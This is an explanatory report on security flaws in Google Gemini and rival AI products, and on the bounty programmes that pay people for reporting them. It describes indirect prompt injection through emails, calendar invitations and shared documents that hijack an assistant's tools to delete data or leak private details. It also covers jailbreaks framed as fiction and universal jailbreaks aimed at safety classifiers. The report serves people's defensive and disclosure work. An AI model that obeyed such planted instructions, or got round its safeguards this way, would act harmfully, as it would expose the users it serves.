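# Finding and reporting security flaws in Google Gemini and other commercial AI products

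## What Gemini is and what counts as a security flaw in it

Gemini is Google's name for a family of large language models and for the assistants the company builds on them. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. The assistants can access users' mail and files, which a model on its own cannot, because Google has connected them to users' accounts, browsers and phones. This access is why people outside the company test the assistants for security flaws. They report what they find to Google, sometimes receive a reward, and often publish an account once Google has had time to fix the flaw.

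### The product family

The consumer app runs on the web, on Android phones and iPhones, on Macs, and in some cars, televisions and headsets. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company collects whatever the user types, says, uploads or shares from the screen, plus location and, on phones, contacts and call and message logs. Users can also connect other apps. According to Google's help page for connected apps, Gemini can then summarise Gmail messages, create calendar events, place calls, send WhatsApp messages on Android and operate smart-home devices.

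A feature named Tasks (formerly Spark) gives Gemini a remote browser, which stores the cookies that log the user in to websites, and a remote computer that saves and runs code. On a Mac, the user can also give it access to chosen folders. In certain Android apps, Gemini can operate the screen to place an order or book a taxi, and on eligible Pixel phones it can call a restaurant. Users can add outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets other software offer its functions to an assistant. Google states that it does not control, monitor or secure the custom servers that users add this way.

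In Workspace, the office suite that Google sells to businesses, schools and public bodies, Gemini sits in a side panel beside Gmail, Docs, Drive and other applications. Google's privacy documentation for Workspace customers (Google, 2026) describes an engine that searches a user's Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat for material relevant to a request. Gemini retrieves only what that user already has permission to open, so a tester who got it to retrieve anything else would have a serious finding. But permission to open a message doesn't show who wrote it, and anyone who knows the user's address can send an email that Gemini can then retrieve.

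The Chrome panel works from the pages the user has open. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* suggests using it to summarize trends across up to ten tabs. With the panel's auto browse feature, Gemini can also click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Auto browse can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is already signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Gemini may hand the task back for steps such as a final payment, and it is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form. Google adds that these safeguards do not guarantee protection against every risk.

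Programmers can use Gemini through *Gemini CLI*, which Google's documentation describes as an open-source agent for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The tools in its tutorial read and write files on the programmer's machine, run shell commands and fetch web pages. Google ended consumer access on 18 June 2026, as Lyalin and Mullen (2026) had announced a month earlier in *An important update*, and moved those users to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Companies with a licence and developers with a paid key kept the old tool, so a flaw in it can still harm users.

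Gemini also comes in enterprise and cloud versions. *The new Gemini Enterprise* (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026) describes an app for employees and an underlying Agent Platform, which grew out of Google's older Vertex AI and lets developers build agents. Connectors bring in the company's data, including data in other firms' systems, such as issues, comments and attachments from Jira, a tool for tracking work (Google, *Gemini Enterprise concepts*). Employees can set agents to run on a schedule or when another business application triggers them, so an agent may act when nobody is watching.

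### How an assistant answers a request

Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise the week's emails about a school bake sale. The software around the model first assembles one long text, called the context. It starts with Google's instructions on how the assistant should behave. The user's request follows, usually with the earlier conversation and any stored facts about the user. The model then predicts what text should come next.

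Here the likely continuation is a tool call, a short structured request to search Gmail for messages about the bake sale. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so ordinary software runs the search and adds the emails to the end of the context. The model then predicts again from the longer text and produces either another tool call or the answer that the user sees. In the command-line tool, Google calls this cycle a reason-and-act loop, and it may repeat many times for a complicated job. The step between the request and its execution matters for security because the software can refuse the call or ask the user first. Google says it checks for threats at this point, and if it finds malicious content or suspicious activity, Gemini notifies the user and excludes the content or blocks the action.

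Suppose that one parent's email ends with a sentence asking whoever summarises the message to finish with a haiku about scones. The user never asked for a haiku, but the sentence is in the same run of text as Google's instructions and the user's request, and it has the same form as a genuine instruction. The model may well add a haiku to the summary. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in retrieved material, which often works, but nobody can predict which instructions a model will still follow.

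Deleting every instruction from incoming mail would not help much either, because the user may want Gemini to follow some of them. The organiser's email, for example, may ask each family to reply by Friday with a number of trays. Whether Gemini should follow an instruction depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from the instruction alone.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a name field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's words separately, so that the database engine never treats the words as a command. A language model offers no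 such separation, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word fragment). Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to rank instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that has none, and he thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem.

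Researchers call the general weakness prompt injection. The term dates from 2022 and means text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the user types the text, and indirect when someone else hides it in material that the model processes for the user, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The scones example is a harmless indirect injection.

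Tool calls make the indirect kind dangerous. An assistant that can only write summaries will at worst write a bad one, but if it can also send mail, the parent could use the closing sentence to request a copy of the whole thread. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them.

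### Vulnerability, jailbreak, wrong answer

Press reports and social media posts often describe three different things as "hacking" an AI system. Google and most other vendors treat them very differently.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone harm a victim by breaking one of the product's security promises. For example, an attacker emails a stranger, who then asks the assistant about the day's messages. The assistant follows instructions in the attacker's email and puts the contents of the stranger's private documents on a web page that the attacker can read. The stranger used the assistant normally and lost data that Google had promised to protect. Google gives a very similar example when it explains prompt injection to Chrome users.

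A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker has trained or told it to refuse. For example, a user asks for forbidden instructions as part of a story, and Gemini supplies them. Google's 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, observes that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, so they don't expose or change anyone else's data. The output may still hurt someone later, and Google concedes in the same review that jailbreaks do real harm, which is partly why researchers still dispute their exclusion from reward programmes. Jailbreaks overlap with direct prompt injection, since the user types the text in both, but a user may inject a prompt only to override the developer's instructions, without seeking forbidden content.

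Gemini may also give a wrong or offensive answer to an ordinary question, for example by inventing a court case or insulting a politician. Google warns users to expect such output and gives them a feedback function, a route for legal complaints and, where data protection law provides for it, a way to request the correction of false personal information. None of these channels leads to the security team. When Google (2023) first published criteria for AI reports, it sent complaints about copyrighted output to a separate channel and excluded harmful answers that anyone could already find online.

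To tell whether a case is a security flaw, it helps to ask who wrote the text that caused the result and who was harmed by it. A false summary is ordinarily a quality problem, but it is a vulnerability if a stranger's email planted the falsehood, for example to send the reader to a fraudulent phone number, because there is then an attacker and a victim. Serious damage without an attacker is not a security flaw. For example, Gemini may misread a request and buy the wrong thing, as Google mentions in its notice, and the user loses money even though nobody attacked the system.

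The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use "flaw" for any condition that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, with or without malice, and treat "vulnerability" as the security profession's word for conditions that may lead to harm. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found wide differences in what each accepts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that suitable channels existed, or which one applied to their finding. A tester who calls a jailbreak a vulnerability is not necessarily being careless, because organizations use the word differently.

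Vendors' policies tend to accept conventional security flaws more often than problems with a model's output. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Flaws that a policy defined by a broken security goal, such as unauthorised access to data, were in scope 91 percent of the time. The figure was 71 percent for prompt injection, 45 for harmful output, 27 for jailbreaks and 17 for hallucination (false output stated with confidence). Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, which security programmes are least likely to accept.

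### Who looks for flaws, and the terms they work under

Google has long relied on outsiders to help find security flaws. When Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced rewards for flaws in generative AI in October 2023, they wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that outside researchers discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities.

Some of these outsiders are independent bug hunters, who work alone or in small teams for money, public credit and a reputation that brings paid work. The money was modest in the first year, when Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products and paid a little more than $50,000, or roughly $350 per report received. Academics want a publishable result, preferably one that holds for several companies' models, and they may have a conference deadline. Security companies sell testing or protective software, so a discovery with a memorable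 name is also marketing for them. Their findings can still be true, but they have a reason to make a flaw sound as alarming as possible, just as the vendor has a reason to play it down, so a careful reader checks what the demonstration actually did.

A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Google calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs, or VRPs. A disclosure policy is the broader term for a vendor's published rules on receiving reports, whether or not it pays for them. The policy may offer public thanks and some protection from legal action. Piao and colleagues found that 36 percent of the vendors in their sample had no disclosure channel.

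Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor first and publishes after the vendor has had reasonable time to fix it. Google applies this to its AI products as it does to its other software, and pays a reward only if the finder gives it that time.

Published accounts of security flaws often cite a CVE number and a CVSS score. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one vulnerability, consisting of a year and a serial number, that lets vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker reaches the system, whether the victim must do anything, and how much damage follows. A score of 9 or more is critical. CVSS rates the difficulty of an attack only coarsely, which suits conventional software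 better than a model that may respond differently to the same input the next time.

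## Google's rules: which findings qualify and what they pay

Google has paid outsiders for reports of security flaws since 2010. Its general Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) began in November of that year. Under its published rules, the program covers, in principle, any web service of Google or its parent company, Alphabet, that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Google runs separate programs for Chrome, Android, its cloud services and its open-source software. Another, the Abuse VRP, covers features that work as designed but can be used to cause harm. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of a technique for shifting a Google Maps listing's rating by posting many fake reviews that Google's systems fail to detect.

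Google first handled reports about AI products through its Abuse VRP. In October 2025 it launched a separate programme for them, and the current rules still cover both security flaws and abuse.

### The first AI rules

When Google added generative AI to its bug bounty rules in October 2023, it published a table of attack scenarios arranged by technique. Google accepted a prompt injection if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets, or if it affected a tool whose answers are used in decisions about users. Getting a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions counted only if those instructions contained sensitive information.

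Google also accepted some reports of less familiar techniques. Training data extraction, which means getting a model to repeat passages it memorised during training, qualified only if the passages were sensitive and non-public. Planting a trigger in a model, or tampering with its training data, so that it later misbehaves on cue qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Adversarial perturbation, which means altering an input so that a model reliably misjudges it, qualified where the model served as a security control, such as a filter for malicious files. Model theft meant extracting the exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a confidential model, so an approximate copy did not count.

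Whether a finding qualified therefore depended on more than the technique. Someone who extracted a private letter from a model could expect to be paid, but someone who exploited much the same weakness to extract a public poem could not.

The payment depended on Google's estimates of how likely an attack was and how much damage it would do. If Google rated both high, it paid up to $13,337. If it rated the likelihood medium and the damage low, it paid between $100 and $500, and if it rated both low, the finder got only public credit. In estimating likelihood, Google considered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and whether the victim would notice. A tester could hardly predict either rating before submitting a report.

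### Eight categories of harm

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the separate AI VRP on 6 October 2025, when Google moved AI issues out of the Abuse VRP. The new table groups attacks by the harm they do, regardless of technique, into two security categories (S1 and S2) and six abuse categories (A1 to A6). The descriptions below follow SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the rewards are the highest base amounts before any bonus.

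| Label | Category | Attack that qualifies | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| S2 | Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1 | Phishing enablement | Persistently inserts web code that other users see on a Google-branded site | $5,000 |
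| A2 | Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| A3 | Context manipulation | Persistently alters a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| A4 | Access control bypass | Takes data from resources that should be out of reach | Below $5,000 |
| A5 | Unauthorised product usage | Turns on server-side features without authorisation | Below $5,000 |
| A6 | Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for someone else | Below $5,000 |

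Google's example of a rogue action is a hidden prompt that makes Google Home, its smart-home system, unlock a door. Its example for S2 is an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats both examples. Both are indirect prompt injections that end in a tool call and have an obvious victim.

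Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets, usually with a fake message or page. An AI feature would fall under A1 if an attacker could use it to leave a fake login form on a real Google page, where visitors have good reason to trust the address. The page must also lack a warning that its content comes from users, and the form must be convincing enough to deceive someone.

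Model theft pays up to $5,000, a quarter of the maximum for a rogue action, even though Google called protecting its models a high priority in 2023. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the same maximum for context manipulation (category A3). Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* adds that A3 covers only manipulation that needs no significant action from the user. A plausible case would be a shared file that silently adds a false entry to Gemini's stored facts about the reader, distorting later answers.

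The categories can overlap in that case. Stored facts about a user are part of the user's data, so a tester could argue for S1, a difference of up to $15,000. One panel handles all these rewards, and Google says it will pay the highest amount possible across the security and abuse tables, so a borderline report should earn the higher reward.

Category S2 covers flaws that leak sensitive data, while A4 covers flaws that let someone access non-sensitive data without permission, such as a configuration file. A5 covers flaws that harm Google itself, for example by letting someone use a paid feature for free. A6 requires lasting problems for another person, so crashing one's own chat window does not qualify.

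Press accounts differ on whether the programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek says it is out of scope, along with jailbreaks and "alignment issues", where a model behaves contrary to its maker's intentions. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities that qualify. The examples for S1 and S2 resolve most of the conflict, because they show that Google pays for what an injection does to a victim, not for merely getting the model to obey. The email that made Gemini append a haiku about scones would earn nothing, while one that made it send the thread to a stranger could qualify as S2.

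### Which product the flaw is in

The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier contains the Gemini apps and the AI features of Google Search and the core Workspace applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Gmail, Drive and Calendar among the core applications. The standard tier contains the remaining Workspace applications, AI Studio (a website where developers try out Gemini models) and Jules (an agent that writes code). A third tier, "other", covers most other AI features in Google's products.

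A rogue action pays up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Data exfiltration pays up to $15,000 in both and $10,000 in the "other" tier, so a leak from a minor product can pay more than a lesser flaw in Gemini. VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* reports a minimum of $100, for denial of service against other users of a standard product. Another source, Briefly, gives the programme's lowest reward as $500, but VPNHub's figure is probably more reliable because it is tied to a specific flaw and product tier.

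Some Gemini features fall under other programmes, so a tester has to work out which component is at fault before reporting a flaw. The Chrome VRP added categories for AI features in 2025, and VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025* reports rewards of up to $20,000 for serious breaches of a security boundary through the browser's agentic features, such as auto browse. The Cloud VRP handles cloud services. Google's programme for open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

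Google also revised its Chrome and Android rewards in 2026. In May it raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the owner and persists on the device. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) also reports rewards of up to $250,000 for a complete chain of exploits against Chrome's main process, plus a bonus for defeating a specific memory protection. Google also dropped some extra payments for simpler Chrome flaws and said it would favour the kinds that automated AI tools struggle to find. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Google partly reversed the cuts and quadrupled the base rates for memory safety flaws, which are errors in how a program handles memory.

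The AI programme's $20,000 is small next to these sums, most likely because AI attacks take less work. Taking over a phone's security chip requires exploiting several rare flaws in sequence, whereas someone with no special equipment can sometimes trigger a rogue action with a well-placed email.

### What Google will not pay for

The largest exclusion covers the content of a model's answers. Google does not pay for reports of false or offensive answers. It also does not pay for jailbreaks, partly because they are hard to tell apart or eliminate. Google still wants to hear about these problems, and Kotsovinos and Flynn direct such reports to the feedback buttons inside each product. The buttons record the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

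Several narrower exclusions come from the 2023 table, and they remain a useful guide to how Google thinks:

- hidden instructions extracted from a model, if they contain nothing sensitive;
- a misclassification that leads to no realistic harm;
- harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible, such as finding a flaw in open-source code that a public scanner would also find;
- anything Google already knows about.

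Many testers miss out on a reward because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. A second tester who independently finds the same flaw a week later gets nothing, however good the report.

Under the general VRP, Google also does not reward reports about sites that partners or suppliers run under its brand, and it cannot authorise anyone to test them. Newly acquired companies are excluded for six months while Google reviews their systems, and bugs reported during that time typically earn nothing.

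Google doesn't guarantee a particular sum, even for a qualifying report. The Abuse VRP rules, which governed AI reports until October 2025, describe the program as experimental and discretionary, and Google can cancel it at any time. Under those rules, the panel may pay less if the attack only works when the victim does something unusual. It may also treat several closely related reports as one, or decide that a single report contains several bugs. Finders pay the taxes on their rewards. They can give a reward to charity, and Google may double the donation. Google donates any reward left unclaimed after 12 months to a charity of its choice. It cannot pay people on sanctions lists or in sanctioned territories, and it no longer pays anyone in Russia.

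### Three invented findings

The base reward can rise for the quality of the report and for novelty. Google took both multipliers from its general VRP and puts the highest possible reward for a single AI report at $30,000. Since the highest base is $20,000, the two together can raise a reward by half at most:

$20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

The same factor should apply to the other rows, because Google states the multipliers for the whole programme. Three invented findings show how the calculation works.

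In the first, an attacker sends a stranger a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the stranger asks Gemini what is on this week, the assistant deletes every appointment. The attacker has changed the victim's data, and the victim did nothing unusual, so the finding belongs in S1. Gemini and Calendar are both flagship products, so the base reward is up to $20,000, and an original, excellently documented report could reach the full $30,000. If the victim had to confirm the deletion in a clearly worded dialogue first, the panel might well pay less or decide that the safeguard had worked.

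In the second finding, a shared document contains instructions that make the assistant send details it has saved about its user, such as a home address and a medical condition, to the document's author. This falls in category S2. In the Gemini app, the base reward is up to $15,000, and the maximum with bonuses is $22,500. For the same flaw in an AI feature of the "other" tier, these figures fall to $10,000 and $15,000. The category depends on what leaks. If only the user's preferred temperature unit leaked, the tester would have trouble calling it sensitive, and the reward would probably drop to that of a minor abuse category.

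The third tester discovers that Gemini will explain how to pick a particular lock if the request is phrased as a scene in a play. The tester typed the prompt and read the answer, and nobody else's account was involved. The finding fits no category and its base reward is zero, so even an excellent report would earn nothing. The feedback button is the right channel for reporting it.

| Finding | Category and tier | Highest base | With full bonus |
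|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation deletes appointments | S1, flagship | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Document leaks saved details | S2, flagship | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| The same leak in a minor product | S2, other | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Jailbreak in the tester's own session | None | $0 | $0 |

The third tester's jailbreak could still help earn a reward. If the same phrasing, hidden in a web page, overcame Gemini's refusal to send a visitor's private data to an outsider, it would be one step in an S2 attack. Google would pay for the finding that the data could be stolen, and the jailbreak would explain how.

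### What Google has paid so far

About one in six of the roughly 140 AI reports Google received in the first year, or about 23, led a product team to make a change. Google observed a similar rate across its wider VRP. A few months later, in its review of 2024, Google (2025) counted more than 150 AI reports and $55,000 in rewards.

Google has paid much larger sums through bugSWAT, a series of live hacking events where invited researchers spend a few days attacking products that Google has chosen. At the October 2025 event in Mexico City, 38 hunters also attended training sessions and exchanged techniques, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*. An earlier event on language models led to two well-known accounts of attacks on Bard, as the Gemini assistant was then called, and on Google's other AI products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives figures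 for that year's four events. The averages in the last column are simple divisions.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (in the 2024 review) | 35 | over $87,000 | about $2,500 |
| AI, Tokyo, April 2025 | over 70 | over $400,000 | about $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1,600,000 | about $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | about $4,900 |
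| AI, Android and cloud, Mexico City, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | about $5,300 |

The average AI report at the Tokyo event earned about fifteen times as much as the average one submitted through the ordinary form during the first year. Google picks people who have already proved themselves for these events, so the difference is a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect. An event's total can also grow after it ends. SecurityWeek first reported $458,000 for Mexico City, and Google's later review gave $566,000 "to date" for the same 107 reports.

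Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers across all its programmes in 2025, including $811,000 to one researcher. The four events account for about a sixth of the total. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* lists over $3.7 million for Chrome, over $3.5 million for cloud services and over $2.9 million for Android and Google's devices.

The share that went to AI is uncertain. SecurityWeek attributes over $890,000 to the AI VRP. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* puts the new programme's payouts at $390,000 and treats $890,000 as the total for all AI flaws in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the programme's payouts at $350,000 and describes the $890,000 as a running total, without giving a year.

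SecurityWeek's list offers some support for heise's reading. It shows the $890,000 alongside $482,000 for non-AI reports to the Abuse VRP in 2025, which suggests that Google counted AI rewards separately from that programme's total for the year. But the figures are hard to reconcile on either reading. Subtracting the new programme's share from the $890,000 leaves at least $500,000 from other channels, while Kotsovinos and Flynn put all AI rewards up to October 2025 at just over $430,000. Google may have paid for some older reports after the new programme opened, or it may count event rewards differently. Until the figures are reconciled, $890,000 is reliable only as an approximate total for AI rewards, and neither figure for the new programme's share is reliable.

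Even a correct total for AI rewards would leave out some rewards for flaws in Gemini. Researchers also found errors in how Android phones run Gemini, including one that let them bypass the lock screen, and heise reports these under the Android programme.

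## Other companies' programmes and the legal protection for testers

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, have much the same policy as Google. They pay outsiders for security flaws, but their open programmes don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. Both also run closed bounties for one narrow and dangerous kind of jailbreak, with top rewards above $30,000, the most Google offers for any AI flaw.

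### The open programmes

OpenAI has run a security bounty programme since April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts companies' bounty programmes. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000, although its Bugcrowd page still listed $20,000 in November. Rewards ordinarily range from $200 to $6,500, and the technology news site DIGIT found an average payout of about $591 over three months in early 2026.

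OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd excludes jailbreaks, with a warning in capitals to stop and not skim. OpenAI pays nothing for getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do them, write malicious code or pretend to be a computer running commands, unless the output also has a verifiable security impact on one of its services. It says that problems with a model's behaviour are not discrete bugs that anyone can fix directly. Even code that really runs may not count, because ChatGPT runs Python in a sandbox (an isolated environment) as an intended feature. A tester who claims to have escaped the sandbox has to show which machine the code reached.

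On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harmful flaws that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Its first category, attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent, largely overlaps with Google's rogue actions and data exfiltration categories. OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents taking forbidden actions on its own website at scale, of output that reveals proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and of ways around account bans. OpenAI still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The security and safety teams can pass reports to each other, so choosing the wrong form should matter little to a tester. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, well under half of Google's base maximum for a rogue action.

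OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacking attack only if the attack works at least 50 percent of the time. This spares its staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker emails 10,000 people whose agents all read the message, a success rate of one in ten still produces 1,000 victims.

Anthropic opened its security bounty to everyone on 7 May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026). Anthropic had previously invited selected researchers to take part through HackerOne, another hosting platform. In its policy of the same date, Anthropic limits the bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code and directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to an email address.

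The policy also divides responsibility between Anthropic and the user of an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, normally asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic was already working on a broad fix for ways to bypass this prompt, and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. If the user has let Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. A report that only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation may earn $100.

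### Paying for one kind of jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. A tester who hides one question about lock-picking in a play has a narrow jailbreak. If the same play worked for every other forbidden subject, the jailbreak would be universal, and much more useful to someone who needs help with each stage of a harmful project.

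Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that defeats its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from giving dangerous answers. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the live filters. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale. The maximum reward was $15,000 in 2024, for testing a safety system that Anthropic had not yet released, and $25,000 in 2025, for a similar exercise.

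OpenAI's bounties reward researchers for getting a model to answer a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number to five, all on biology. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and the first person to succeed would receive $25,000. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Since 27 July only GPT-5.6, the next model, has been in scope.

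A fixed set of questions gives everyone the same task, which partly addresses Google's complaint that jailbreaks are hard to compare. It also concentrates the money on one severe danger. In 2024, Google instead announced plans to give grants to selected researchers, who would study jailbreaks and help it develop ways to judge them.

To get this access, participants must accept limits on what they can publish. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say they took part, but they need its consent to describe a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. For an academic who needs a publishable result, $35,000 may not be worth these limits. People outside the programme can still use a form to send Anthropic universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

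| Programme | Entry | What earns a reward | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI VRP | Open | Harm to users' accounts or data, model theft, some abuse | No reward |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Open | Security flaws in OpenAI's systems | No reward without a verifiable security impact |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Open | Hijacked agents and other material harm | No reward |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | By application | Answers to a set of biological questions | Up to $50,000 if universal |
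| Anthropic security bounty | Open | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No reward; report by email |
| Anthropic Model Safety | By application | Detailed answers to harmful biological questions | Up to $35,000 if universal |

### Microsoft, Meta and the wider industry

In a University of Edinburgh study, Piao and colleagues looked for security reporting channels at 264 AI vendors, drawn from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt, a small file in which a website can publish its security contacts. They found that 40 percent of the vendors ran a bounty, 16 percent had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8 percent gave little more than a contact address. The rest had no channel.

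They then examined the 48 policies that mentioned AI risks and sorted 422 passages from them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 of the passages as a check. Their agreement score, Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The study's acceptance rates for different flaws rest on these counts:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Accepted |
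|---|---|---|---|
| Access to others' data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (theft) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages need caution because the counts are small. If two of the companies that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the rate would have risen from 27 to 45 percent. The hallucination rate comes from one favourable policy out of seven, which is 14 percent, though the study's introduction gives it as 17. The gap between the rates for jailbreaks and those for data access or model theft is too wide to depend on one or two policies.

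Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 of them proactive, meaning that the company mentions AI flaws and gives researchers some way to report them. Only nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage AI reports and explain their criteria. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, direct AI problems to a separate channel that offers no rewards. OpenAI's classification is out of date, because the researchers collected policies only up to August 2025 and OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

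The silent profile contains 115 vendors whose policies do not address AI flaws. These vendors may still fix such flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine, although its policy never mentions AI. But testers have less idea beforehand how such a company will respond.

The remaining 103 vendors are classed as restrictive, 96 of them because they have no reporting channel. For those 96, the label reflects a general neglect of security reports more than any view of AI. The other seven explicitly exclude AI flaws, though at least one does so only temporarily.

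Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to refine its rewards and how it evaluates reports. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Meta lists reasons for reducing a payment, such as the attack gaining only limited internal access, and excludes behaviour that testers can't reproduce consistently. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first to accept reports of model extraction, seven years after academics published the first such attack.

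Companies with a separate AI policy do not always pay more for AI flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes with public information on AI rewards, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw.

These findings describe what companies publish, which may differ from what they do with a report. The researchers could not see the terms of ten invitation-only programmes, and Gartner's lists favour established companies over small ones that build on someone else's model. The researchers' preliminary look at these smaller companies suggests that they may well have fewer reporting channels.

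### What a safe harbour protects

A person who probes someone else's computer system can break the law even with good intentions. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and injured companies can sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted material, such as encryption on software. A vendor can also close a tester's account for breaking its terms of service.

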